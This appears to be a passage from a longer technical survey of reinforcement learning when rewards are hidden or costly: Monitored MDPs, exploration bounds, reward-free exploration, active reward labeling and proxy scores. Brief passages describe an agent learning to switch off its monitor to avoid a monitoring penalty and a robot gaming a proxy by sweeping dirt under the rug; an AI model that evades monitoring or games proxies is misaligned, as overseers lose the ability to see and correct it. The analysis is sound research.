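In active reinforcement learning, the learner can see any reward by paying for it. Often it has no such option. A homeowner who has gone to work can't comment on how the robot washes the dishes, and a kitchen camera doesn't cover the stairs. The task stays the same, since spilled water is just as bad when the owner is out. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe such situations formally. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.)

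### The environment and the monitor

The model has two parts. The *environment* is the task itself, with state $s^e$, action $a^e$ and reward $r^e$. The *monitor* is a second process that determines whether the learner sees $r^e$. It has its own state $s^m$, such as whether the owner is home. It may also have its own actions $a^m$, such as asking to be watched, and its own reward $r^m$, such as −0.2 for each step that a sensor runs. The pair $(s^e, s^m)$ is the *joint state*, and the learner chooses a joint action $(a^e, a^m)$. After each step it sees $r^m$ and the output of the *monitor function* $M$:

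$$\hat r^e = M(r^e, s^m, a^m).$$

This output is either a number or ⊥, the symbol for an unseen reward. The learner must maximize the discounted sum of $r^e + r^m$, including any $r^e$ it does not see.

Parisi and colleagues assume that the monitor is *truthful*, meaning that $\hat r^e$ always equals $r^e$ or ⊥. A fixed penalty for each request to see the reward is the special case in which the monitor has one state and two actions, ask and don't ask. In general, a request can fail, or the robot may have to press a button in another room before it sees any reward.

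The reward $r^e$ depends only on the environment's state and action, so the robot gains nothing by spilling water where the owner won't look. A delayed reward based on the owner's later complaint would not ensure this, because the water might dry before she comes home.

The monitor's own reward, $r^m$, can still give the robot a reason to avoid being watched. In one test task, each monitored step reduces the reward by 0.2, so the optimal policy turns the monitor off on the way to the goal. That is harmless once the robot knows the task, but a designer who wants the robot to stay under supervision would need a different $r^m$.

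### Five ways to handle a missing reward

Parisi and colleagues tested five versions of Q-learning on a grid of nine cells with a reward of 1 at the goal. In the first task, the robot can ask to see its reward, for a penalty of 0.2 per step. The second task adds cells with a penalty of −10. In the third, a button in one cell turns monitoring on and off. The table shows whether each version learned the optimal policy. Each version's result was the same in all 100 runs.

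| Treatment of ⊥ | Ask | Ask, with penalties | Button, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | No | No | No |
| Skip the update | No | No | No |
| Separate values for $r^e$ and $r^m$, maximize their sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate values, choose $a^e$ first and then $a^m$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fill in ⊥ from a reward predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the robot treats a hidden reward (⊥) as 0, it walks through the penalty cells without asking to be monitored, because their −10 then counts as 0. If it instead skips the update whenever the reward is hidden, it learns only from monitored steps and keeps giving up reward to be monitored.

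The third method fails in one corner of the button task. The values for $r^e$ are highest for going down, along the safe route. The values for $r^m$ are highest for going right, through the penalties, because ending the episode sooner stops the monitoring charge. The action with the highest sum is neither down nor right, and the robot walks into the wall. The fourth method never turns the monitor off, because pressing the button is an environment action with no benefit for $r^e$.

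The reward predictor is a table of the average reward seen so far for each environment state and action. It ignores the monitor's state, so a penalty that the robot saw while the owner was home also counts when she is out. Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this table finds an optimal policy if the learner can reach every joint state from every other, every environment reward is visible in some situation, and the monitor is truthful. An oracle learned up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

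### When some rewards never appear

If no situation ever shows the reward for some action, many reward functions fit everything the learner could observe. The problem is *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal under all of them, and *unsolvable* otherwise. The earlier shredding example was unsolvable because the papers upstairs could be trash or somebody's records. If the monitor never shows any reward, any policy could be the best one, and Parisi and colleagues call the problem hopeless.

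*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an unsolvable problem with three choices. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, and the agent never sees which. A *minimax-optimal* policy is the best policy assuming that every reward the agent can never see has the lowest possible value. An agent following this policy goes up, even if the chest is there.

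In the paper's experiments, a snake is worth −10, gold 0.1 and the chest 1, so going left has the higher expected reward only if the probability of a chest exceeds 92%. An agent that assumes the worst therefore loses little reward. If a snake were worth −0.1, the threshold would be just 18%, but the minimax-optimal agent would still not go left.

The criterion is also stricter than the one in the shredding example, where shredding a pile with probability 0.25 kept the worst-case shortfall at 0.75. A minimax-optimal robot maximizes the worst-case reward, so it never shreds a pile. This avoids the loss of 3 from destroying records, but gives up a reward of 1 per pile if the papers are trash.

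### Why optimism fails

Optimistic bandit algorithms never accept a penalty to see a reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling show in *Beyond Optimism* that an optimistic learner can also get stuck in tasks with several steps, because rewards it can't see don't lower its high initial estimates. Their agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large one at the far right. It sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty.

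Suppose the agent initially values both coins at 10, although they are worth 0.1 and 1. It takes the left coin because it is closer and sees ⊥, so its estimate stays the same. It does the same in every later episode. Pressing the button would correct the estimate, but the agent expects a penalty for pressing it and no benefit. A reward predictor doesn't help, because it has no coin rewards to learn from.

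*Beyond Optimism* handles hidden rewards by separating exploration from estimated rewards. At each step $t$, the algorithm finds the joint state-action pair that the agent has tried least often and counts the number of tries, $N$. If $\log t / N$ exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for that pair. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 10,000 if it has tried any pair fewer than 10 times, and at step 1,000,000 if it has tried any pair fewer than 14 times.

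To find its way, the agent learns a *successor function* for each pair, which estimates the discounted number of future visits to that pair. It learns this function by Q-learning, with an artificial reward of 1 for each visit to the pair and 0 otherwise. The agent can always see this reward, even when the monitor hides the environment's reward.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling prove that the share of time spent exploring shrinks toward zero while the agent still tries every pair infinitely often. Its expected value is below

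$$\frac{|S||A|\,D}{t}\left(\frac{\log t}{\bar\beta} + 1\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, $D$ bounds the expected number of steps to reach any pair, and $\bar\beta$ is the threshold. With 1,000 pairs, $D = 20$ and $\bar\beta = 1$, this is 30% after a million steps and 0.4% after 100 million.

In tests with 100 runs per task, this was the only method that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every task and monitor. Optimism was the best method when the agent saw every reward and the outcomes of its moves were certain, but it failed even with a monitor that hid nonzero rewards half the time.

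The method wastes visits by spreading them evenly, including over pairs that can't matter. It also has no rule for rewards that never appear, so its predictions for them keep their random starting values.

### Exploring without chasing hidden rewards

Kazemipour and colleagues address both weaknesses with Monitored MBIE-EB, a variant of an existing algorithm called model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. The learner estimates how the environment and monitor respond to actions, plans with these estimates, and adds a bonus for each thing it is uncertain about. The planning reward for a joint state $s$ and joint action $a$ is

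$$\bar R^e + \frac{\beta^e}{\sqrt{n_e}} + \bar R^m + \frac{\beta^m}{\sqrt{n_m}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_{\text{joint}}}}.$$

$\bar R^e$ and $\bar R^m$ are the average rewards seen so far, and the three constants set the sizes of the bonuses, which are, in order, for the environment's reward, the monitor's reward and the transitions. The count $n_m$ is how often the learner has taken $a^m$ in $s^m$, and $n_{\text{joint}}$ is how often it has taken $a$ in $s$. The count $n_e$ is how often it has taken $a^e$ in $s^e$ and seen the reward.

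Separate bonuses let the robot reuse what it has learned. If it has mopped the kitchen 100 times with the owner watching, the first bonus is small even on evenings when she is out. The other two bonuses still depend on whether she is home.

Without a further change, the learner would seek unobservable rewards forever. If $\beta^e = 2$, the first bonus falls to 0.2 after 100 visible rewards. For a reward that never appears, the count stays at zero, which the algorithm treats as one to avoid dividing by zero. The bonus therefore stays at 2, and the robot would still be attracted to the place after a million visits. To prevent this, Monitored MBIE-EB replaces the first two terms with the lowest possible reward until the learner has seen the actual reward at least once.

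This pessimism creates the opposite problem. If the monitor shows a reward only 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that the robot hasn't seen it after 20 tries. A pessimistic robot would stop trying long before that. The algorithm therefore mixes in *observe episodes*, in which it ignores the task and plans to see rewards it has never seen. In these episodes, the planning reward for such a pair, tried $n$ times without success, is

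$$1 - e^{-b/n} + \frac{\beta^{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $b$ and $\beta^{\text{obs}}$ are constants. The first part is an upper estimate of the probability that the next try will reveal the reward. With $b = 5$, it is 0.39 after 10 failures, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 1,000. The robot thus gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear.

In the theoretical version, all the observe episodes come first, like the queries in the bandit problem. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With a base-2 logarithm, about 10 of the robot's first 1,000 episodes are observe episodes, and about 20 of its first million.

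### How long learning takes

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first finite-sample bound for monitored problems. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value at all but

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{|S||A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}\right)$$

time steps. $H$ is the maximum episode length, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms, including the dependence on $\delta$. The bound covers solvable problems too, because in those the minimax-optimal policy is simply the optimal one.

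The formula is easier to read as a product of four factors:

- The learner has to try each pair about $1/(\rho\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ times. Halving the error takes four times as many visible rewards, and if the monitor shows one reward in 20, each visible reward takes 20 tries.
- There are $|S||A|$ pairs. Both numbers count joint states and actions, so a monitor that is on or off doubles $|S|$.
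- A policy that falls short by $\varepsilon$ may run into an unfamiliar pair only rarely, which adds a factor of $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ episodes.
- Each episode has up to $H$ steps.

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100,000. In a simpler bandit setting, Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the dependence on $1/\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

The dependence on $|S|$ may be worse than in the stated bound. The theorem requires about $|S|^2|A| / (\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5)$ observe episodes. At up to $H$ steps each, these alone would exceed the stated total whenever $|S|$ is larger than $1/\rho$. For an office with 200 joint states, 5 actions, 200 steps per episode, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the stated total is $4 \times 10^{16}$ steps, ignoring constants, and the observe episodes would take ten times that. Like the earlier regret bounds,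 this bound is far too loose for scheduling.

### Results on 48 benchmarks

The main comparison used eight small tasks, mostly grids, each combined with six monitors. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than the directed exploration of *Beyond Optimism* in 43 of the 48 combinations and did about equally well in the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues tuned its constants by hand for each environment, so its advantage without tuning is unclear.

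Every reward in those 48 tasks is visible in some situation. To test unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues added a grid called Bottleneck, which has cells whose rewards never appear. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid these cells and reach the chest, even when the monitor showed other rewards only 5% of the time. It took about 30% fewer steps when it was given the monitor's behavior in advance. Directed exploration kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards. It can eventually find the minimax-optimal policy if its predictor starts with pessimistic values, but it was still slower than Monitored MBIE-EB in tests with those starting values.

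The hidden cells in Bottleneck all had a true reward of −10, the lowest possible, so the pessimistic assumption was correct. The experiment could not show how much this assumption hurts performance when the hidden cells are harmless.

### Monitors that distort

A simple distortion can break the method. Parisi and colleagues describe three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B loses 10 in one direction and earns 2 in the other, while a round trip between B and C loses 1 and earns 1, so going back and forth between B and C is best. But if the monitor clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, as many reinforcement learning programs do, both round trips appear to earn 0. More data can't correct this, and learning from misleading rewards requires some access to a better judgment of what the rewards should be.

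A truthful monitor may not be enough either. The monitor function can depend on $r^e$, so it can hide some values more often than others without showing a false one. Suppose one way of clearing the table usually earns 1 but breaks a glass one time in ten, which earns −10. The average reward is −0.1. If the owner overlooks half of the broken glasses, the robot sees 1 in 90% of cases, −10 in 5% and ⊥ in 5%. The visible rewards average 0.42, so the action looks worthwhile. The convergence proof treats the average of the visible rewards as the true average, which also requires that the chance of seeing a reward doesn't depend on its value. Most of the benchmarks would not expose this problem, because in the grids each outcome has a fixed reward.

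### From tables to neural networks

All of these algorithms count visits to individual states, which is feasible only in small problems. Directed exploration also needs a successor function for every pair, so 1,000 pairs require a million table entries. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026; preprint 2025) replaces the tables with neural networks. In one task, a robot waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid, with more than $10^{21}$ possible states. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. When the robot could ask to see its rewards for a penalty of 0.2 per step, the version with a reward predictor came close to the optimal return and learned to stop asking. The version that counted ⊥ as 0 asked constantly, and the version that skipped updates when the reward was ⊥ learned to ask whenever it watered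 a plant.

In a second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, since watering plants in the right half might be the wrong thing to do. A minimax-optimal robot would assign −1 to everything it could do there and stay on the left. The neural predictor, trained only on the left half, generalized its estimates to the right half, and the robot watered the plants on both sides about equally well.

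Mohammedalamen and Bowling then placed cacti in the right half, where watering one gives a reward of −1. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different in its input. To measure such errors, the researchers divide the predictor's mean squared error on hidden rewards by its error on visible ones. This ratio was 1.004 without cacti and over two billion with them. The second ratio is so large mostly because the denominator was tiny. Predicting 1 when the truth is −1 gives a squared error of 4, so the error on visible rewards must have been around a billionth. Computing the ratio also requires the hidden rewards, which a real robot's designers wouldn't have.

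One remedy is to train 500 reward predictors from different random starting points. The *k-of-N* method draws $N$ of them at a time and improves the policy's average result under the $k$ most pessimistic. Suppose six of ten predictors give 0.8 for watering an unfamiliar plant and four give −0.9. The average of all ten is 0.12, which favors watering, but the average of the five lowest is −0.56, which favors not watering. For a familiar dry plant, all ten predict about 1, so the robot waters it under either average.

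Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this in a garden with new kinds of plants in the unmonitored half. The ordinary policy watered one new kind about 4 times per episode (95% interval 0.8 to 8). The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16% to 30% more often than the ordinary policy. The experiment measured only how often the robot watered, so it doesn't show whether watering the new plants less was right.

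The monitored half of this garden also contained cacti, so the predictors had learned that some plants shouldn't be watered. Predictors trained only on ordinary plants might all give a high reward for watering a cactus, and then the lowest prediction would be as wrong as the average.

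## Exploring first and labeling rewards afterwards

A robot doesn't need rewards to learn where its actions lead, so it can do that learning before anyone supplies them. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the robot practices for some episodes and records states and actions without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to compute a good policy from the record alone. The record must be good enough for any reward function, including one that somebody designs after studying the record's gaps.

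The motivation for exploring first is that engineers often revise a reward function many times before a robot behaves as they want. An ordinary algorithm would have to practice again after every revision.

### Reaching every state that matters

Random wandering doesn't produce a good record. A robot that picks among 5 actions at random has about 1 chance in 10 million of making 10 particular choices in a row, so it may never see a room that takes 10 correct choices to reach. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues learns to reach each place on purpose:

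1. For each state $s$ and each step $h$ of the episode, it sets up an artificial reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 for everything else. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds policies that reach $s$ at that step as often as possible.
2. It changes those policies so that they choose at random once they arrive, which ensures that the record contains every action there.
3. It puts the policies for all states and steps into one pool, draws one at random for each new episode, and records what happens.
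4. It counts the recorded transitions to estimate $p(s' \mid s, a)$.
5. When a reward function arrives, it plans with these estimates, for instance by Bellman updates.

Some states are nearly impossible to reach whatever the robot does. Jin and colleagues call a state *significant* at step $h$ if some policy reaches it then with probability at least $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, and ignore the rest. Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps per episode, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from the best policy. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step to ignore, each occurs with probability below $\delta$, and each can change the return by at most $H$. Ignoring them therefore lowers the return by at most $SH \cdot \delta \cdot H = \varepsilon/2$. With 100 states, 200 steps and $\varepsilon = 10$, the robot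 can ignore a state at a given step if every policy would reach it then in fewer than one episode in 800,000.

Each action in a significant state appears in the record at a rate of at least $1/(2SAH)$ times the highest rate any policy could achieve, where $A$ is the number of actions. The factor $SAH$ appears because the pool has policies for $SH$ targets and each target has $A$ actions to try. The factor of 2 allows for imperfect policies.

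### An example with three rooms

Suppose the robot leaves its charger either left or right and stays in the room where it ends up. Going left leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and the lab with probability 0.1. Going right leads to the lab with probability 0.2 and the storeroom with probability 0.8. Going left is the best way to reach the kitchen, and going right is the best way to reach either of the other rooms. A pool of these three policies, one for each room, sends the robot left on a third of the evenings. It then visits the kitchen on 30% of evenings, the lab on 17% and the storeroom on 53%. Each room gets at least a third of the visits it would get under the best policy for reaching it.

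Over 300 evenings, the robot goes left 100 times and reaches the lab 8 times. It goes right 200 times and reaches the lab 44 times. It therefore estimates the probability of reaching the lab as 0.08 going left and 0.22 going right, while the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. After this exploration, someone assigns a reward of 0.1 to the kitchen and 0 to the storeroom, and tries three different rewards for the lab.

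| Reward in the lab | Estimated value, left / right | True value, left / right | Robot goes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.132 / 0.110 | 0.14 / 0.10 | Left | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.156 / 0.176 | 0.17 / 0.16 | Right | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.172 / 0.220 | 0.19 / 0.20 | Right | 0 |

The same 300 evenings of exploration can be used for all three rewards. The robot chooses the wrong direction only where the two are nearly equally good, so the mistake reduces its reward only slightly.

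### Why the number of states enters squared

Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm finds near-optimal policies for every possible reward function after

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^4AH^7}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. They treat the second term as minor, but it is smaller than the first only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(S^2H^2)$, or $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ for the office. They also prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. When the learner sees its reward from the start, about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ are enough. For an office with 5 actions and $\varepsilon = 10$, that is 200,000 evenings with a known reward and at least 20 million without one.

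The extra factor of $S$ arises because the reward can be chosen after exploration. Suppose an action in the lobby leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability, and the robot has tried it 400 times. It has entered each room about 4 times, give or take 2. If someone fixed the reward beforehand, say 1 in half of the rooms and 0 in the others, most of these errors cancel, and the estimated value of the action is off by about 0.025. But someone who knew the errors could put the 1s in exactly the rooms that the robot entered more often than expected, which would make the estimate too high by about 0.2. Reducing that error to 0.025 takes about 60 times as many tries, and this multiple grows in proportion to the number of rooms.

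One factor of $S$ is therefore the number of states from which the robot acts, and the other is the number of states where it may end up. The proof of the lower bound uses a building with many such lobbies, all leading to the same rooms with nearly equal probabilities. A reward function can reward the robot for visiting any one lobby and then reaching any combination of rooms, so the robot has to know in detail how likely each lobby is to lead to each room.

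### Tighter bounds and fixed lists of rewards

Later algorithms for the same problem reduced the power of $H$. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reduces the uncertainty about the value of every policy under every reward, without a separate search for a policy that reaches each state. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) lowers the power again with an exploration bonus that shrinks as $1/n$ with the number of tries $n$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the rewards of a whole episode add up to at most 1, the bound in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is about $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ and depends on $H$ only through logarithms. For problems too large for a table, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes an agent that uses its own uncertainty as the exploration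 reward.

Few designers need a policy for every conceivable reward. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) considers a list of $N$ tasks whose rewards are hidden during exploration. Its algorithm, UCBZero, runs optimistic Q-learning with every reward set to zero, so only the bonuses for rarely tried actions guide the robot. Its bound is $\log(N)\,H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $S$ is no longer squared. The rewards are fixed before any errors occur, so they can't be designed around those errors. In the lobby example, the largest error over 1,000 such rewards would typically be about 0.08, compared with 0.2 for a reward designed around the errors.

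In this task-agnostic setting, the robot has to estimate each reward function from noisy samples, which makes it harder to serve an unlimited number of tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that the factor $\log N$ is unavoidable. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, later reduced the bound to $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ when the number of tasks is moderate and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. They assume that transition probabilities can differ from step to step, and in that setting even a learner that knows its reward can't do better in the worst case. They choose exploration policies by how useful the collected data will be to a pessimistic offline algorithm, then run such an algorithm on that data.

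| Rewards to serve | Source | Main term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward function | Jin and colleagues | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any reward function | *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any reward function | *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Fixed list | Zhang and colleagues | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
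| Fixed list | Li and colleagues | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |

### Transitions counted, labels not

These bounds measure the number of practice episodes, not the effort of obtaining rewards. In the setting of Jin and colleagues, the robot is given the complete reward function. They argue that learning the reward is typically not the bottleneck, because good exploration visits every significant state and action many times anyway. This holds if each visit comes with a reward, but if an expert has to supply the rewards, the visits don't reduce the expert's work.

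Zhang and colleagues assume a sampled reward for every recorded transition of every task. Even 200,000 evenings of 200 steps contain 40 million transitions, and at three seconds per label an expert would need over 33,000 hours to label them for one task. This calculation doesn't show how many of those labels the robot could do without.

The algorithm in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) first explores without rewards, then shows an expert a small selection of the recorded states and actions. The expert labels each action "good" or "bad". The true reward is 1 if $f(s,a) > ½$ and 0 otherwise, where $f(s,a)$ is the probability that the expert labels action $a$ in state $s$ "good".

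To choose what to ask, the algorithm looks for pairs of candidate functions that nearly agree on everything it has already selected. It then selects the state and action on which two such candidates disagree most. This choice doesn't depend on the expert's answers, so the expert can label the whole selection in one sitting. The algorithm then fits $f$ to the answers by least squares and rounds the result to a reward of 0 or 1. The number of labels is at most about

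$$\frac{H \cdot \dim^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\dim$ measures how complicated the set of candidate functions is (about $d$ for linear functions of $d$ features). The margin $\Delta$ is the least distance between $f(s,a)$ and ½.

This formula does not depend on the number of states or the accuracy $\varepsilon$. If the expert calls an action good 80% of the time, estimates of 0.6 and 0.95 both round to a reward of 1. Once every estimate is on the correct side of ½, the learned reward is exactly right and more labels cannot improve it. A better policy then requires more practice episodes but no more expert time.

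This depends on the margin. An expert who is right 80% of the time on every question has $\Delta = 0.3$. If the expert is right only 55% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the bound is 36 times larger. A single borderline action, which the expert calls good 51% of the time, would lower $\Delta$ to 0.01 for the whole problem. The set of candidate response functions must also contain the expert's true one. A reward of 0 or 1 can't represent that throwing out a phone is worse than missing a mess, although Kong and Yang outline an extension to rewards with several levels.

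With 10 features, 200 steps and $\Delta = 0.3$, the formula gives about 222,000 labels before constants, more than the 100,000 combinations of state, action and step in the office. It compares better when there are too many states to list. The formula includes the factor $H$ because the algorithm learns a separate reward function for each step. If the inspector's standards stay the same all evening, one function would presumably be enough, and the formula would give about 1,100 labels.

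In a small simulation with a linear reward, Kong and Yang needed about 70 labels to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when they didn't actively choose the questions. With $\Delta = 0.05$, getting within 0.01 took about 2,000 steps in the environment and 150 labels. They tested only a small set of states, without neural networks or human experts.

### Comparing episodes after exploration

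Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for comparisons between whole episodes. Their algorithm first learns the transitions without rewards. Then it repeatedly picks two policies whose typical episodes differ in a respect that earlier pairs left uncertain. For the robot that always shredded one pile of papers per emptied bin, it might pair an evening of emptying bins with an evening of shredding papers. It runs each policy once and stores the two episodes. It asks people to compare the episodes in each pair only after collecting all the pairs, so many people can work in parallel without waiting for the robot. Finally, it fits a Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is linear in $d$ features, and plans with that reward.

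Leaving out $H$ and some constants, it needs

$$\frac{S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{pairs of episodes and} \ \frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{comparisons.}$$

An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which asks for comparisons while it explores, needs the first number of both episodes and comparisons. The later algorithm's number of labels doesn't depend on the number of states, as in Kong and Yang's work. But it does depend on $\varepsilon$, because the reward here is continuous and the learner can't round its estimate to the exact answer.

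The quantity $\kappa$ measures how little a comparison reveals when one episode is much better than the other. It grows roughly as $e^{r_{\max}}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. Verdicts on whole evenings have the same weakness when the totals are far from zero. With 100 states, 5 actions and 10 features, the two formulas behave very differently as returns grow:

| Largest return | $\kappa$ | Pairs of episodes, times $\varepsilon^2$ | Comparisons, times $\varepsilon^2$ |
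|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 509,000 | 9,100 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.8 million | 2.3 million |

For the smaller return, exploring first means that people compare only one pair in 56. For the larger one, the saving has almost disappeared.

Zhan and colleagues propose asking about single actions instead. A person sees one state and two possible actions, and judges which is better if the robot acts optimally from then on. The exponent in $\kappa$ then depends on how much one action can change the return, which is often far less than the whole return. If an episode can earn 10 but one mistake lowers the return by at most 1, $\kappa$ falls from about 22,000 to 5. Comparing actions this way is harder for a person, though, because it requires knowing what optimal behavior would look like after each one.

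In the 2017 Pong ablation, the agent learned from early labels to avoid losing points but not to win any. Collecting all labels in one batch after exploration is meant to avoid this problem, because the exploration phase deliberately reaches every significant state, including those that only skilled play reaches. The guarantee covers tables and linear models, but a neural network that explores poorly could still leave the same gap. PEBBLE applies a modest version of the idea by starting with 10,000 unlabeled steps, but both PEBBLE and the 2025 method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues continue to collect comparisons during training.

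### Exploration data and neural networks

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) tests the two-phase approach on simulated robots. In its framework, ExORL, an agent first collects a million steps without rewards. The researchers then use a formula to compute a reward for every recorded step, and an offline algorithm learns a policy from the labeled data. They compare nine ways of exploring, including random actions, and five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each.

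One dataset that a simulated two-legged walker collected without rewards was enough to nearly solve both standing and walking once rewards were added, while running remained further from the optimum. The researchers also recorded an agent that was learning to stand, and trained policies for four tasks on each kind of data. Policies trained on the reward-free data scored 106% higher on average. This comparison favors exploration because the other agent had practiced only one of the four tasks. It also used TD3, an algorithm without pessimism, which suits varied data. A version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded actions did best on single-task data and struggled with the exploration data.

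On a simulated cheetah, the policies for running remained well below the optimum, probably because the agent had explored too little fast running. More exploration data generally helped, though on the walker's running task the gains began to level off at 10 million steps, short of the optimum.

A formula computed a million reward labels in each of these experiments, so labels were not scarce. ExORL therefore supports exploring first, but it doesn't test labeling afterwards with only a few expert rewards. Its data would still be a demanding test of reward predictors, because the "survival instinct" experiments showed that rewards matter more when logs mix many kinds of behavior.

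### When only a small region matters

A robot that explores a whole building wastes most of its practice if its task concerns only the ground floor. Zhang and colleagues reply that UCBZero has the same bound for a single task as the algorithm it is based on, which sees rewards and balances exploring with earning them. They conclude that earning rewards during learning doesn't necessarily make learning faster. The earlier algorithm isn't the fastest for a single task, but the bound of Li and colleagues matches the best possible.

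Both replies concern the worst case, where the reward could be anywhere and even a learner that sees rewards has to search the whole building. They don't apply when the designer knows from the start that only the 10 ground-floor states out of 100 matter. If the robot needs to try each of its five actions 100 times in every state, covering the whole building takes 50,000 tries, while covering the ground floor takes 5,000.

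Whether the difference matters depends on how many episodes a label is worth. If every step were a useful try, the extra 45,000 tries would take 225 episodes. At Christiano's figure of 1,000 episodes per label, that is less than a quarter of one label. If a label is worth only 10 episodes, as it might be for a physical robot, the extra tries are equivalent to about 22 labels.

Yarats and colleagues found that broad exploration hurt on a task where a robot arm has to reach a target. Data from random actions beat data from all eight exploration methods, because those methods drove the arm to positions outside its workspace while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. Full coverage may not be necessary either. When they mixed exploration data with data from one task, a mix with 25% exploration data gave nearly the same results on new tasks as exploration data alone.

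Labels can be wasted in the same way. Kong and Yang's algorithm is designed to estimate the reward accurately at every recorded state and action, including the unavoidable hallway squares. After exploration, the robot knows the layout and could ask the expert only about rewards that might change its plan, as in the value-of-information rules of Krueger and colleagues. The expert could then no longer answer all the questions in one batch, because each answer affects which question is worth asking next.

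Exploration can also damage the office. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues tries every action in every significant state, including emptying the bucket onto the floor and throwing out phones. The 2016 formulation would count those evenings toward the robot's performance, but the reward-free theorems do not count them. Leaving them out is reasonable in a simulator. Before a physical robot explores this way, its designers would have to block the most harmful actions, which requires knowing something about the reward in advance.

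## A few expert reviews combined with many cheap proxy scores

Most learners have some reward to guide exploration, because a proxy score, such as the office camera's dirt count, is usually available for every episode. Combining these scores with a few expert reviews should let the learner benefit from the camera's frequent feedback without learning from its mistakes. It should also remove the robot's incentive to sweep dirt under the rug, as the 2016 proposal argued.

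### Treatment rules from hospital records

In *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2020) combine expert reviews with proxy scores to find a rule for choosing between two drugs at two points in a patient's treatment. The true reward is whether the patient responded, which a person has to determine by reading the clinical notes. Software can count surrogates for this reward, such as mentions of bowel surgery in the notes, for every patient.

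Their version of Q-learning works backwards. One regression predicts the final outcome from the patient's history and the second drug. The program adds the predicted outcome under the better second drug to the earlier outcome, and this sum is the target of another regression, for the first drug. Most patients lack both outcomes, so the method fills them in:

1. **Imputation.** A flexible model, such as a random forest, learns from the reviewed patients to predict outcomes from history, treatment and surrogates.
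2. **Refitting.** The program measures the model's errors on the reviewed patients and adds a correction that removes them on average. Each patient's error comes from a model that did not train on that patient.
3. **Projection.** The program fills in corrected outcomes for the unreviewed patients and runs the regressions on them.

Refitting makes a wrong imputation model tolerable. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of the reviewed patients on drug A respond and 50% of those on drug B, while their charts show 60% and 55%. For the unreviewed patients, the model predicts 68% and 52%, which refitting corrects to 58% and 57%. Drug A's apparent advantage shrinks from 16 points to 1.

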